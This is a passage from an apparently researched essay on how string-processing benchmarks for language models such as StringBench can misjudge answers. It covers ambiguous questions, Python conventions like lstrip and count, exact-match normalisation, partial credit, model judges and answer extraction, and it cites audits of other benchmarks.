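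Each program had to return the published answer when given the original values, and a language model checked the new questions for contradictions and ambiguity. GPT-5 had up to 20 attempts at each problem. It succeeded on all 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for about $100 in total, and on all 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American maths competition, for about $11 each. On Beyond-AIME, a harder and less widely used set, it succeeded on 89 out of 100. Once a program works, each new question costs almost nothing, and anyone can reproduce it because the seed for every draw is recorded.

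Six auditors with PhD-level training in scientific or technical subjects then solved new questions from AIME and Beyond-AIME without seeing the code. They compared their answers with the program's, judged whether each question was clear, and found no errors in 209 new variants. Cheng and colleagues give 1.4% as an upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence, because if 1.4% of all such variants were faulty, a sample of 209 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. Variants of the same problem share a program, so their errors may occur together. Counting each of the 149 original problems once raises the bound to 2.0%, which is the safer figure to use.

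This is good evidence that a program can answer the question as worded, but it does not carry over directly to StringBench. Cheng and colleagues started with published questions whose answers were known, so they could check each program against those answers. When they changed the calculation itself to make harder problems, they lost that check, and many more items needed repair. Wang and colleagues started with the programs and had no independent answers. A person could supply some by working out one short example for each template. With three templates for each of 1,511 tasks, that would be about 4,500 answers, far fewer than a hand-made key would need.

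When Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models on the new variants, average accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 84.46% to 70.25%, and every model did worse.

| Source | Original problems | New variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the original AIME problems. GSM8K is also widely known, but it is so easy that familiarity makes little difference. Beyond-AIME is hard but has circulated less. The same pattern appeared when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants, so it does not depend on using GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested, to write them.

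Harder arithmetic may also explain part of the drop. Bean and colleagues point out that competitors take AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and new numbers may be less convenient. One AIME 2024 problem gives two measurements of a triangle, 13 and 6, and the answer is 468. In a new variant the measurements are 89 and 22, and the answer is 11,748. But accuracy fell only half as far on AIME 2025, which comes from the same competition and whose problems the researchers altered by about the same amount. Awkward numbers can't easily account for that difference. Familiarity therefore probably explains at least half of the 14-point drop, and the arithmetic may explain some of the rest.

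The new variants also changed the ranking. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on AIME 2024, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. A similar test would be easier to run on a string benchmark, because replacing random strings doesn't remove any conveniently chosen values. If a model scored much higher on StringBench's published random strings than on new ones of the same length, familiarity with the published strings would be the likely reason.

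## When the program answers a different question from the one asked

Running a program shows what it returns, but not whether the English question asks for the same thing. Wang and colleagues argue that having GPT-4o write StringBench's questions from the code keeps the questions and code aligned, but a question that describes its program imprecisely can pass all of their filters.

Wang and colleagues print three randomly selected items, one from each dataset, which suggest that some programs answer a different question from the one asked. One item asks for the first 29 characters of a sentence in Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, and has only one sensible answer. The answers to the other two depend on conventions that the questions do not state. Three items are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are easy to check by hand.

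### Two sample questions from StringBench

The hash question asks for the "index" of "dc", and the key is 12. "Index" is a programmer's word, and most programmers would count from 0. Someone who does not program has no reason to do so, and will answer 13 if they count from 1. Both are good answers to the question as worded.

The key to the random-string question is harder to defend. The question asks for "every 4th character from the start" of a random string, up to the 50th character. The string begins with these 16 characters:

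`N/5qe!wj8U*8dvsN`

The key, `Ne8d/U/+)?n&G`, matches the Python slice `s[0:50:4]`, where `s` is the whole string. This slice returns characters 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 49. But if a teacher asks every fourth child in a line to step forward, the fourth, eighth and twelfth children step forward. On that reading, the answer is characters 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 48, or `qj8N'Nn5AJ4W`.

"From the start" could mean that the first character is included, or only that counting begins there. The second reading is at least as natural, and a person who has never used Python would probably choose it. Exact match gives no credit for the 12 characters this reading produces, although finding them takes the same skill as finding the 13 in the answer key.

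Both answers leave out a space that the paper prints near the end of the string. The key fits the string only without that space, so a line break in the table probably caused it. The printed hash has a similar space, and without it the hash has 32 characters, a standard length for hashes.

### Removing "5f" from the start of a hash

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang and colleagues use a third StringBench item to illustrate what their training achieved. The task is to remove the leading characters in "5f" from a hash that begins "5ff84790c472". The answer key begins "84790c472", so the program removed three characters.

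The task uses Python's `lstrip` function, which treats "5f" as a set of characters. The function deletes characters from the left end, in any order, until it reaches one outside the set. From "5ff84790c47…" it deletes the 5 and both f's. Before training, Qwen3-8B treated "5f" as a sequence, deleted it once and answered "f84790c47…". Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure and call it an off-by-one error.

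The answer key's interpretation fits the wording better. Taken literally, "the leading characters in '5f'" means the leading characters that are either 5 or f, and a question about the sequence would more naturally say "remove the leading '5f'". Still, the question includes no instruction to continue after the first match, and someone who sees "5f" at the start of the string could reasonably delete just that. Qwen3-8B wrote that it was removing the first two characters, and it removed two. It handled the characters correctly and differed from the key only in interpretation, so calling the error off-by-one is misleading.

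Python programmers have trouble with the same distinction. The strip functions remove given characters in any order, while `removeprefix`, available since Python 3.9, removes one exact sequence (Real Python, *Removing Prefixes and Suffixes*). Sweeney (2020) proposed `removeprefix` and its counterpart for suffixes in *String methods to remove prefixes and suffixes*, after repeated "user confusion" on Python's mailing lists and bug tracker. The tutorial site datagy names `lstrip` as one of the functions whose unexpected behaviour led to the change.

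| Python code | Output |
|---|---|
| `"5ff84790".lstrip("5f")` | 84790 |
| `"5ff84790".removeprefix("5f")` | f84790 |

If professional Python programmers expect the first line to do what the second does, a model that reads an English paraphrase the same way has made an understandable mistake.

The trained model's explanation has the answer starting at the third character, which would give "f84790…", the same answer as before training. The model then output "84790…", which matches the key. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it interpreted the operation correctly, but its explanation describes the interpretation they count as wrong.

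This kind of mismatch is easy to miss because the two readings usually give the same answer. When a hash begins with "5f", they differ only if the next character is also 5 or f. Each character is one of 16, so this happens about one time in eight. A designer who checked the template on a single hash would probably see nothing wrong.

### Other places where Python and English differ

Several other common functions return something that a careful reader might not expect:

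| Question | Python's answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many times does "ana" occur in "banana"? | 1 | 2 |
| Write "don't stop" in title case. | Don'T Stop | Don't Stop |
| Write the German word "straße" in capitals. | STRASSE | STRAẞE |
| How many characters does "café" have? | 4 or 5 | 4 |

In "banana", "ana" appears at positions 2 to 4 and again at positions 4 to 6. Python's `count` returns 1 because it does not use the middle "a" twice. O'Reilly's *Methods of String Objects* specifies that the function counts "nonoverlapping occurrences". The Python documentation's *String Methods* page for version 2.0 mentions only "the number of occurrences", so even an official description can leave out the detail that decides the answer. Single characters cannot overlap, so this problem does not affect questions about the r's in "strawberry".

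The title-case example is worse because Python's answer is wrong by any ordinary standard. The `title` function treats an apostrophe as the end of a word and capitalises the letter after it. If a designer computed the answer key this way, a model would lose the mark for writing "Don't Stop" instead of "Don'T Stop".

The German word "straße" has two acceptable spellings in capitals. Python's `upper` function replaces ß with "SS", the traditional spelling, but German spelling rules have also allowed a capital ẞ since 2017. DevTut's tutorial *String Methods* warns that case changes are not one-to-one or reversible. Python's replacement also adds a letter, so in a composite task that converts "straße" to capitals and then counts the letters, the program returns 7, though the original word has six.

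Python's `len` function returns 4 or 5 for "café", depending on how the computer stores the accent. The function counts code points, the numbers Unicode assigns to elements of writing such as letters and accent marks. An é can be a single code point or an e followed by a separate accent mark, and the two versions look identical on screen. Reversing the longer version puts the accent at the front of the string, detached from its e.

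These cases are rare in English but routine in other scripts. The Hindi word "की" is a consonant with a vowel sign attached. Many readers would call it one character, but Python counts two. StringBench has questions in 200 languages, and its template for `len` uses the phrase "the number of characters". Wang and colleagues attribute their annotators' low score on multilingual text to unfamiliar scripts, but even a fluent reader of Hindi might disagree with the answer key on questions about length.

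StringBench's random strings can cause a similar problem, because they include invisible characters such as tabs and line breaks. If a question displays a line break as `\n`, the reader sees two characters where Python counted one.

Most simple tasks are clearer than this. Wang and colleagues print templates for ten of their 49 atomic tasks, and eight of them, such as joining two strings or checking how a string ends, would be hard to misread when the input is English text or a hash. The template for stripping characters from both ends has the same ambiguity as the "5f" question. The template for `count`, "Check the occurrence of {x} within string {a}", is also unclear, because a model could answer with a number, a position or "yes". Composite tasks make up nearly all of the benchmark, and a single unclear step makes the whole question unclear.

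### How often experts find mismatches

Two audits of other benchmarks give some idea of how common these faults can be. In the first, part of the VeRA study, auditors found no errors in new mathematics questions that kept the original calculation. Cheng and colleagues also made harder questions by changing the calculation, so there was no published answer to check the program against. For example, a question in which Alice gives Bob some apples might now have her buy more afterwards, so the program has to add them.

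These harder questions went through the same automatic checks for working code and clear wording as the others. GPT-5 then judged each question in five trials, two with the program's answer and three with a slightly altered one. A question passed only if GPT-5 classified at least four of the five answers correctly. On one set of problems, this check rejected 44% of the candidate questions whose code had run successfully.

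People then solved the surviving questions without seeing the code, and accepted 1,733 of 2,299, or 75.4%. They found three kinds of fault that running the code could not reveal:

- The program mishandled a boundary, such as whether a value had to be a whole number.
- The question allowed two readings, although the code computed only one answer.
- The chosen numbers made the problem trivial.

The first two kinds of failure are mismatches between the question and the program. In the third, the answer is right but the question is too easy, so the mismatch rate must be somewhat below the 24.6% of questions that failed. Repairs fixed 454 of the 566 failed questions, raising the usable share to 95.1%.

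| Source of the original problems | Accepted at first audit | Accepted when a judge had picked the hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | 1,043 of 1,321 (79%) | not tried |
| AIME 2024 II | 63 of 70 (90%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Beyond-AIME | 365 of 500 (73%) | 69 of 100 (69%) |
| AMO-Bench (olympiad problems) | 155 of 244 (64%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |

For the right-hand column, GPT-5 wrote up to five versions of each problem and kept the one it rated hardest. Those versions had more faults in all three sources. Complicated questions are easier to get wrong, and a question with a faulty key can also look difficult because nobody's answer matches the key. The questions that every model fails are therefore a good place to look for mismatches in a string benchmark.

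The 24.6% figure does not carry over to StringBench. String programs are usually simpler than competition mathematics, so they should have fewer faults. But GPT-4o is much weaker than GPT-5, and StringBench's questions went through fewer checks. StringBench relied on GPT-4o to rank its own templates, so the most important result for it is that some ambiguous questions remained after a language model had searched for ambiguity.

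The other audit concerns text-to-SQL benchmarks, which test whether a system can turn an English question into a working query in SQL, the language used to query most databases. Annotators write a reference query for each question, and the scorer runs it alongside the system's query and compares the results. The answer key is therefore computed, but it depends on queries that people wrote.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports faults in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent searched for faults by running test queries, and human experts made every final decision. An example can have more than one fault.

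| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the logic of the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query misuses the tables or the data in them | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator misunderstood the subject | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous or does not specify the output | 78 | 18 |
| Any fault | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

The most common fault has no close equivalent in string tasks, because they have no tables to misunderstand. The faults in the first and fourth rows are more relevant. Together they affect between 16% and 31% of the BIRD examples, depending on how much they overlap. In some, the question asks for values strictly between two limits, but the query uses a command that includes the limits. In seven Spider questions, a system gets credit only if it removes quotation marks from its output, which the question does not mention.

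One BIRD example shows how a wrong program can produce a right answer. The question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorts the lap times as text, so a lap of 11 minutes counts as faster than one of 2 minutes because "1" comes before "2". The database had no lap long enough to expose the mistake, so Jin and Zhu added one. Most inputs also hide the difference in the "5f" question.

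These faults changed the leaderboard. Jin and Zhu sampled 100 BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that needed it, and tested 16 systems on both versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. Systems moved five places on average, so ranking reversals like the one shown earlier with invented numbers do happen in practice. Some systems had also been marked correct for repeating the annotators' mistakes. One lost marks on two questions after the correction because, like the annotators, it had not removed duplicates before counting.

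An error rate above 50% is surprisingly high for a benchmark whose makers used double-blind annotation and expert review. It partly reflects how closely the auditors checked, since an earlier audit of the same examples had found faults in 32%. SQL queries are also much longer than most string programs. But the audit shows that mismatches can arise even when no language model writes the questions.

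### Ways to repair a mismatch

The simplest fix is to state the convention in the question. CharBench (Uzan and Pinter) ends its position questions with "Start counting from 0", which removes the ambiguity. The examples above could be fixed the same way, by asking for "the 1st, 5th, 9th and so on" instead of "every 4th character", or by telling the model to "delete characters from the left end for as long as they are 5 or f".

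But designers can only state the conventions they notice. CharBench also asks how many "unique characters" appear in "balloon". The expected answer is 5, for b, a, l, o and n. A reader could answer 3, because "unique" literally means the only one of its kind, and only b, a and n appear once. Programmers commonly use "unique" to mean "different", and most models probably understand it that way.

CharBench's results do not show whether some models read "unique" as "appearing only once" rather than "distinct". GPT-4o did better on this task when a larger share of a word's letters were distinct, with a correlation of 0.462. The two readings give the same answer when no letter repeats, so this pattern could arise either because the model sometimes used the other reading or because it overlooked repeated letters. The wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. For "balloon", a model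 that counted only letters appearing once would answer 3, while one that missed the repeats would answer 6 or 7.

Models can help find ambiguous questions. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that generates SQL questions about simulated companies. Several models independently write a query for each question, and if a judge model finds more than one valid reading, the platform adds a constraint such as a date range. For questions that combine several conditions, a second model must also be able to work out the original query from the English alone.

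A designer could adapt this to strings by having a second model write a program from each question, then comparing the two programs' outputs on thousands of strings. That would catch many bugs in composite tasks with little effort. It would be less good at catching Python conventions that readers may not share, because a model trained on a lot of Python may interpret "leading characters in" as a description of `lstrip` and reproduce the function exactly. The two programs would then give the same output on every string, even though many human readers would answer differently.

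People who solve the questions without seeing the code are a better test of the wording, as the VeRA audit shows. They should include some non-programmers. The people who wrote Python in StringBench's human study agreed with 98.24% of the key, but they probably shared some of the designers' habits. The choice of string also matters. "Banana" reveals the problem with counting "ana", and a hash that starts with "5ff" reveals the problem with `lstrip`, but most strings reveal neither problem.

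Another option is to accept every valid answer. This is nearly free of risk for the "every 4th character" question, because the two answers have almost nothing in common and a model is unlikely to produce the second by accident. It works badly for positions. If the scorer accepts both 12 and 13 for the "dc" question, it will also accept 13 from a model that counted from 0 and slipped by one, which is the kind of mistake the question should detect. A better rule would score all of a model's position answers twice, once for each convention, and keep the higher total. A model could then use either convention but would gain nothing by switching between them.

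Finally, the designer can drop the English description and show the code. CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, does this in two tasks. In output prediction, the model is given a function and an input and must predict what the function returns. In the other task, it is given the function and an output and must supply an input that produces that output. Several inputs may be right, so the scorer runs the function on the model's answer and checks that it returns the given output.

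Showing the code removes the ambiguity, since `"5ff84790".lstrip("5f")` has only one correct output. It also changes the skill being tested, because the model now has to know what `lstrip` does. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, before their training, scored 70.6% on CRUXEval, which shows the code, and 26.2% on StringBench, which describes the task in English. The tasks and strings differ too, so the gap does not measure the effect of the English wording. Showing the code is the right choice for testing whether a model can trace a program, but testing how a chatbot will handle a request from someone who has never heard of `lstrip` requires clear English instructions.

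## Exact matching and the answers it misjudges

Even when the answer key is correct, the scorer can mark a right answer wrong. It sometimes fails to find the model's answer in the reply. When it does find the answer, it compares it with the key, and under exact match, the rule StringBench uses throughout, the two must be identical.

Many benchmarks tidy both texts before comparing them, a step known as normalisation. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, builds it into the definition of exact match:

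score = 1 if norm(answer) = norm(key), otherwise 0

Here norm is a function specific to each benchmark. It might trim spaces from both ends, ignore capitalization, or remove quotation marks. Wang and colleagues' definition of accuracy for StringBench includes no such step.

Without normalisation, exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because of a harmless difference in wording or format. Of the ten atomic tasks that Wang and colleagues print, three ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether one string contains another. Python returns "True" or "False", so strict exact matching rejects "Yes" even when it is correct. A list of accepted answers fixes this with no risk, unlike most other fixes, because a model that answers "Yes" cannot have meant "False".

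### When a space is part of the answer

In a string-processing question, a trailing space may be part of the answer, so the scorer can't always safely delete it as it could after "Napoleon" in a history quiz.

The Shona question from StringBench asks for the first 29 characters of a sentence that begins "Felicia, rakamboita dutu rechikamu". If it had asked for the first 25, the correct answer would be "Felicia, rakamboita dutu" followed by a space. A model that miscounted and stopped at 24 would give the same words without the space. The two answers look identical on screen, but only the one with the space is correct.

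A scorer that trims spaces accepts both answers. A scorer that keeps them rejects the wrong answer, but it may also reject a right one if other software trimmed the reply before scoring. This would not be rare for questions of this kind, because spaces make up 14 of the sentence's 139 characters, so a cut at a random point leaves a space at the end about one time in ten.

Line breaks cause similar trouble, and StringBench's random strings can contain them. If the task is to reverse a string made up of "ab", a line break and "cd", the right answer is "dc", a line break and "ba". A model may write this on one line as `dc\nba`, because `\n` is Python's code for a line break. Exact match rejects that reply, since the key has five characters and the reply has six.

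Converting `\n` into a real line break in both texts before comparing them could make the scorer accept wrong answers. If a question asked the model to replace each line break with the two characters `\n`, as programmers do to fit a text on one line, a model that returned the text unchanged would be marked correct.

A better solution is to ask for answers in a notation that makes every character visible, such as a quoted string in which `\n` always means a line break and `\\` always means a backslash. The scorer can decode the reply and compare it strictly with the expected answer.

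### Normalisations that erase the task

Normalisation rules from other subjects can erase much of a string answer. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses rules from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. These rules lowercase everything, remove punctuation, turn hyphens into spaces and drop words such as "a" and "the". They would reduce StringBench's key `Ne8d/U/+)?n&G` to `ne8dung`, so a model could omit all six punctuation marks, get every capital wrong and still receive full credit.

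Milder rules have the same weakness:

| Normalisation | Right answer it rescues | Wrong answer it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore capitals | "true" for "True" | "lantern", when the task is to put it in capitals |
| Remove punctuation at the ends | "nretnal." for "nretnal" | "stop!", when the task is to delete the exclamation mark |
| Turn hyphens into spaces | "twenty-one" for "twenty one" | "well-known", when the task is to replace the hyphen with a space |
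| Straighten curly quotation marks | "don’t" for "don't" | The original text, when the task is to straighten its quotation marks |

The last of these is safe for nearly all questions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses it when searching for copied text, along with similar conversions for long dashes and special spaces. It also applies NFC, a standard Unicode procedure that merges a letter and a separate accent into one character where a combined form exists. With NFC, the two versions of "café" match, although a question about the number of code points would still need a stricter rule.

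All the wrong answers in the table are the original string, unchanged. This suggests a quick test that designers can run on every question, which is to compare the input with the key before and after normalisation. If the two differ before it but match after it, a model can get the mark by returning the input unchanged, and the question needs a stricter rule. The test would miss the trailing space in the Shona example, so it is not enough by itself.

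Designers can also choose a different matching rule for each kind of answer. *EMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, compares web addresses, filenames and dates strictly but gives partial credit for other text. A string benchmark could ignore capitalization only in yes-or-no answers.

### How often checkers reject right answers

The best measurements of these errors come from mathematics, where developers use rule-based checkers both to score benchmarks and to train models. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such checkers on a reasoning model's answers to questions from four maths datasets. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct, and its judgments closely matched those of humans on a sample of 1,000.

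Almost everything the checkers accepted was correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest collection. They also wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models. Those models solve harder problems, whose answers are often complicated expressions that can be written in many ways.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, and the checker may reject a much smaller share of all right answers. In the earlier example, where the model is 95% accurate and the scorer rejects 3% of right answers, more than a third of the rejected answers are right.

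The most common cause of misjudged answers was a difference in wording ("1 and 3" for "1,3"), followed by formatting ("f(x)=2x" for "f(x) = 2 x") and then notation. Differences in wording and spacing also matter in string processing, but some of the other causes, such as writing "1000" for "10³", hardly apply.

Differences in spacing and punctuation can cause many correct answers to be rejected. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of one checker's failures. That checker accepted the code for the fraction ½ but rejected the same code followed by a full stop. Models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for real replies. They do show that "accuracy"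 can measure quite different things on two benchmarks.

Xin points out that most of these failures are easy to fix, because a maths checker can safely ignore a final full stop. A string benchmark can't always ignore it, because the full stop may be part of the sentence the model had to copy.

Allowing a margin for numbers causes the opposite error, because wrong answers can pass. One of Xin's checkers accepts numbers that differ from the key by up to one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. *EMemBench* allows a 1% difference for decimal numbers. In a string benchmark, counts and positions have to match exactly, since a 1% margin would accept 127 as the length of a 128-character hash.

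*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, a study closer to string processing, describes different scoring rules for different groups of programs. If an answer key was in JSON, a format for structured data, the scorer generally compared the contents and ignored the layout. For programs based on NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, every byte had to match.

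The researchers also calculated what would have happened if they had only trimmed spaces and line breaks from both ends. That rule would have rejected 12 answers that they accepted and accepted five that they rejected. These 17 answers are about 0.15% of the 11,151 they graded, so the choice hardly affects the overall result. But all five extra acceptances were for NetworkX programs, where the strict rule had accepted only six of 840 answers. Trimming would have nearly doubled that number, so a few lenient decisions can make up much of the score on a test that almost every model fails.

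### Long answers and sudden improvements

Because one wrong character fails the whole answer, scores depend heavily on answer length. If a model gets each character right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it gets an n-character answer right with probability qⁿ. StringBench's hashes have between 32 and 128 characters, and the answers to many tasks, such as reversing, contain every character of the hash.

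| Length of answer | 99% accuracy per character | 99.9% accuracy per character |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72% | 97% |
| 64 | 53% | 94% |
| 128 | 28% | 88% |

Each of these answers is marked correctly, because a hash with one wrong character is a different hash. But a score of 28% suggests that the model can barely do the task, even though it gets 99 characters in 100 right. Real mistakes also tend to cluster, for instance when a model loses its place. At the same accuracy per character, clustering leaves more answers with no errors, so real scores would usually be higher than those in the table.

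The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per character, its score on 128-character answers rises from 28% to 88%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of effect in 2023 to question claims that new abilities appear abruptly as models grow. Scores jumped sharply under exact match but improved gradually under smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token.

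### What partial credit rewards

One response is to give credit for answers that are nearly right. In an example from Wang and colleagues, exact match gives zero to GPT-4o's attempt to reverse a 64-character string. The model swapped two digits, left out a 3, inserted an extra 1 nine characters later, and got three letters wrong near the end.

Comparing the answers position by position gives it 49 out of 64, or 77%. This is harsh in its own way, because the missing 3 pushes the next nine characters out of place and they all count as wrong. Edit distance avoids the problem. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, which is seven here. *EMemBench* converts it into a score:

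score = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

GPT-4o's attempt gets 1 − 7/64, or 0.89. That seems a fair description of how close it came, but the same formula gives odd results on other tasks:

| Task | Reply | Exact match | Edit-distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a 64-character string | GPT-4o's attempt | 0 | 0.89 |
| Delete the last character of a 64-character string | The original string | 0 | 0.98 |
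| Find a position; the key is 12 | 13 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Find a position; the key is 12 | 92 | 0 | 0.50 |

A model that ignores an instruction to delete a character scores higher than one that makes a serious attempt at a reversal. The score is meaningless for numbers, since 92 and 13 score the same against a correct answer of 12, though 92 is much further away. A measure that checks only which characters appear, regardless of order, would be even worse for reversals, because it would give full marks to a model that returned "lantern" unchanged.

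Partial-credit scores are also a poor measure of how often a model is fully right. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on translating strings by formal rules. Two common partial-credit measures consistently overestimated exact-match accuracy, and the gap often widened as the strings got longer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found only a weak correlation between exact match and edit distance measured in tokens on a word-unscrambling task.

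Designers can reduce the credit for copying by scoring only the text that the model had to produce itself. *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (2026), which tests models that imitate the output of computer commands, reports one score for the whole reply and another for the generated parts, so that correctly copied text cannot hide mistakes elsewhere.

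Exact match should remain the main score for string tasks, because people who need a reversed hash or a decoded password need every character to be correct. Edit distance is a useful additional diagnostic because it helps separate models that get a few characters wrong, as GPT-5 seems to have done on ciphers, from models that cannot do the task.

### Questions with many right answers

Some questions have several right answers, however carefully the designer words them. If the task is to rearrange "tca" into a word, "cat" and "act" are both right. A Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, can also be ambiguous if the question does not give that number. For example, "fkhhu" could decode to "cheer" or "jolly".

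*Reasoning Core* (2026) audits 105 question generators from *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of programs that generate reasoning problems and score the answers. Six, including those for jumbled letters, jumbled sentences and Caesar ciphers, store one answer as the key without establishing that it is the only correct one. A whole sentence in Caesar cipher is very unlikely to have two sensible solutions, but jumbled letters easily can.

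A designer can avoid the problem by using only questions with a single correct answer, as *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) does for logic puzzles. This is simple but rules out some useful tasks. If a question has only a few correct answers, the key can list them all. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, keeps every valid answer when a puzzle allows more than one.

A request such as "Write a 12-character password with at least two digits and no repeated characters" has too many right answers to list, so the benchmark needs a checking program instead of an answer key. The program would count the characters and digits and look for repeats. *ReSyn* (2026) pairs all its questions with checking programs for this reason, and one program can serve every question of the same type.

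A checking program can have bugs. The audit in *Reasoning Core* found a scorer that gave full credit to any non-empty reply. Its answer keys were "True" and "False" stored as text, and Python treats any non-empty text as true, including "False". Testing the scorer only on right answers would not have revealed the fault, so designers also need to test it on wrong answers, especially near misses and the unchanged input.

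### Language models as judges

A language model can also decide whether an answer matches the key. It would probably accept "Yes, it does" for "True" without a rule for it. But Gupta and Joshi report that, on the same maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At these error rates, a true gap of 55 points between two models would shrink to about 49 points with the checker and 28 with the judge.

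Huang and colleagues got better results by applying the rules first and using a model to check only the answers the rules rejected. This combination accepted about three percentage points more of the right answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were right. However, some of the judges they tested were easy to fool. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model, accepted 44.4% of wrong answers that consisted of meaningless symbols such as "{", while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%.

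Judging string answers is probably harder than these maths results suggest. To mark a reversed hash, the judge has to detect whether two 64-character strings differ in a single place, and it processes both as tokens. This comparison is itself a string-processing task, which ordinary code performs perfectly. If the judge reviewed everything that exact match rejected, it would receive all the near misses, which are the wrong answers it is most likely to accept. The judge would be more useful for yes-or-no answers and numbers written as words, but a short list of accepted forms can handle most of those without a model.

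## How prompt wording and reply format change the score

A scorer has to find the answer in a reply before comparing it with the key. Suppose a model is asked how many r's are in "strawberry" and replies, "There are 3, at positions 3, 8 and 9." A scorer that takes the last number in the reply will read 9 and mark the correct answer wrong.

The prompt can make the task easier or harder. "s t r a w b e r r y" has the same letters as "strawberry", but the tokenizer splits it differently, so a model may count the r's correctly in one and not the other. This can change the score even if the answer key is correct and replies are compared with it perfectly.

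### How scorers find the answer

Most scorers look for the answer with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a number. If the first pattern finds nothing, the scorer tries looser ones. *ABCD* (2026), a study that uses multiple-choice questions, reports that the first pattern worked on over 95% of most models' replies, but on only about 70–80% of the replies from two DeepSeek models. For the rest, the scorer used the looser patterns, which are more likely to pick up the wrong text.

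Patterns can also contain assumptions that fail for some replies. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scorer for maths questions in several languages that treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any zeros after it. It would read the German "1.000", which means one thousand, as 1.

Strings are harder to extract than numbers because text from the question can look like an answer. The reply `The reverse of "lantern" is "nretnal"` has two quoted strings, and a scorer that takes the first will get the input. Quotation marks can also be part of the answer. One of the random strings that Wang and colleagues print contains an apostrophe, so a scorer that looks for text between single quotation marks could cut off part of an answer.

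### How often replies break the required format

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports format failures in unusual detail. The prompt told models to put their prediction in a JSON object with a single field named "output". Of 11,151 replies, 1,231 (11.0%) broke this rule. The researchers searched those replies for an answer anyway and found a correct one in 276.

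| Model | Reasoning | Replies that broke the format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 1.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 3.5% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 8.3% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 24.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 26.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 2.9% | 6.3% |

Rejecting every reply that wrapped its answer incorrectly would have lowered overall accuracy from 39.1% to 36.6%. The drop is modest because only 22% of these replies were correct, compared with 41% of the others.

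The study doesn't report how many of the 276 right answers came from each model, but the totals limit how much the ranking could have changed. Among the five stronger settings, a swap would have required more than 200 of the 276 to come from a single model. The two weakest settings are much closer together, and about 40 such answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off would have put it last.

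Other benchmarks show larger effects. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in solving linguistic puzzles, compares answers with the key by position, so one missing line can make a model lose credit for every answer after it. Simple repairs to the replies, such as removing item labels, raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1. The repairs never lowered a score and did not affect models whose replies were already clean, so they changed the gaps between models.

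Reply format can even change which of two models ranks higher. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when answers were scored with regular expressions, but Qwen came out ahead when humans graded them.

### Unfinished reasoning that looks like an answer

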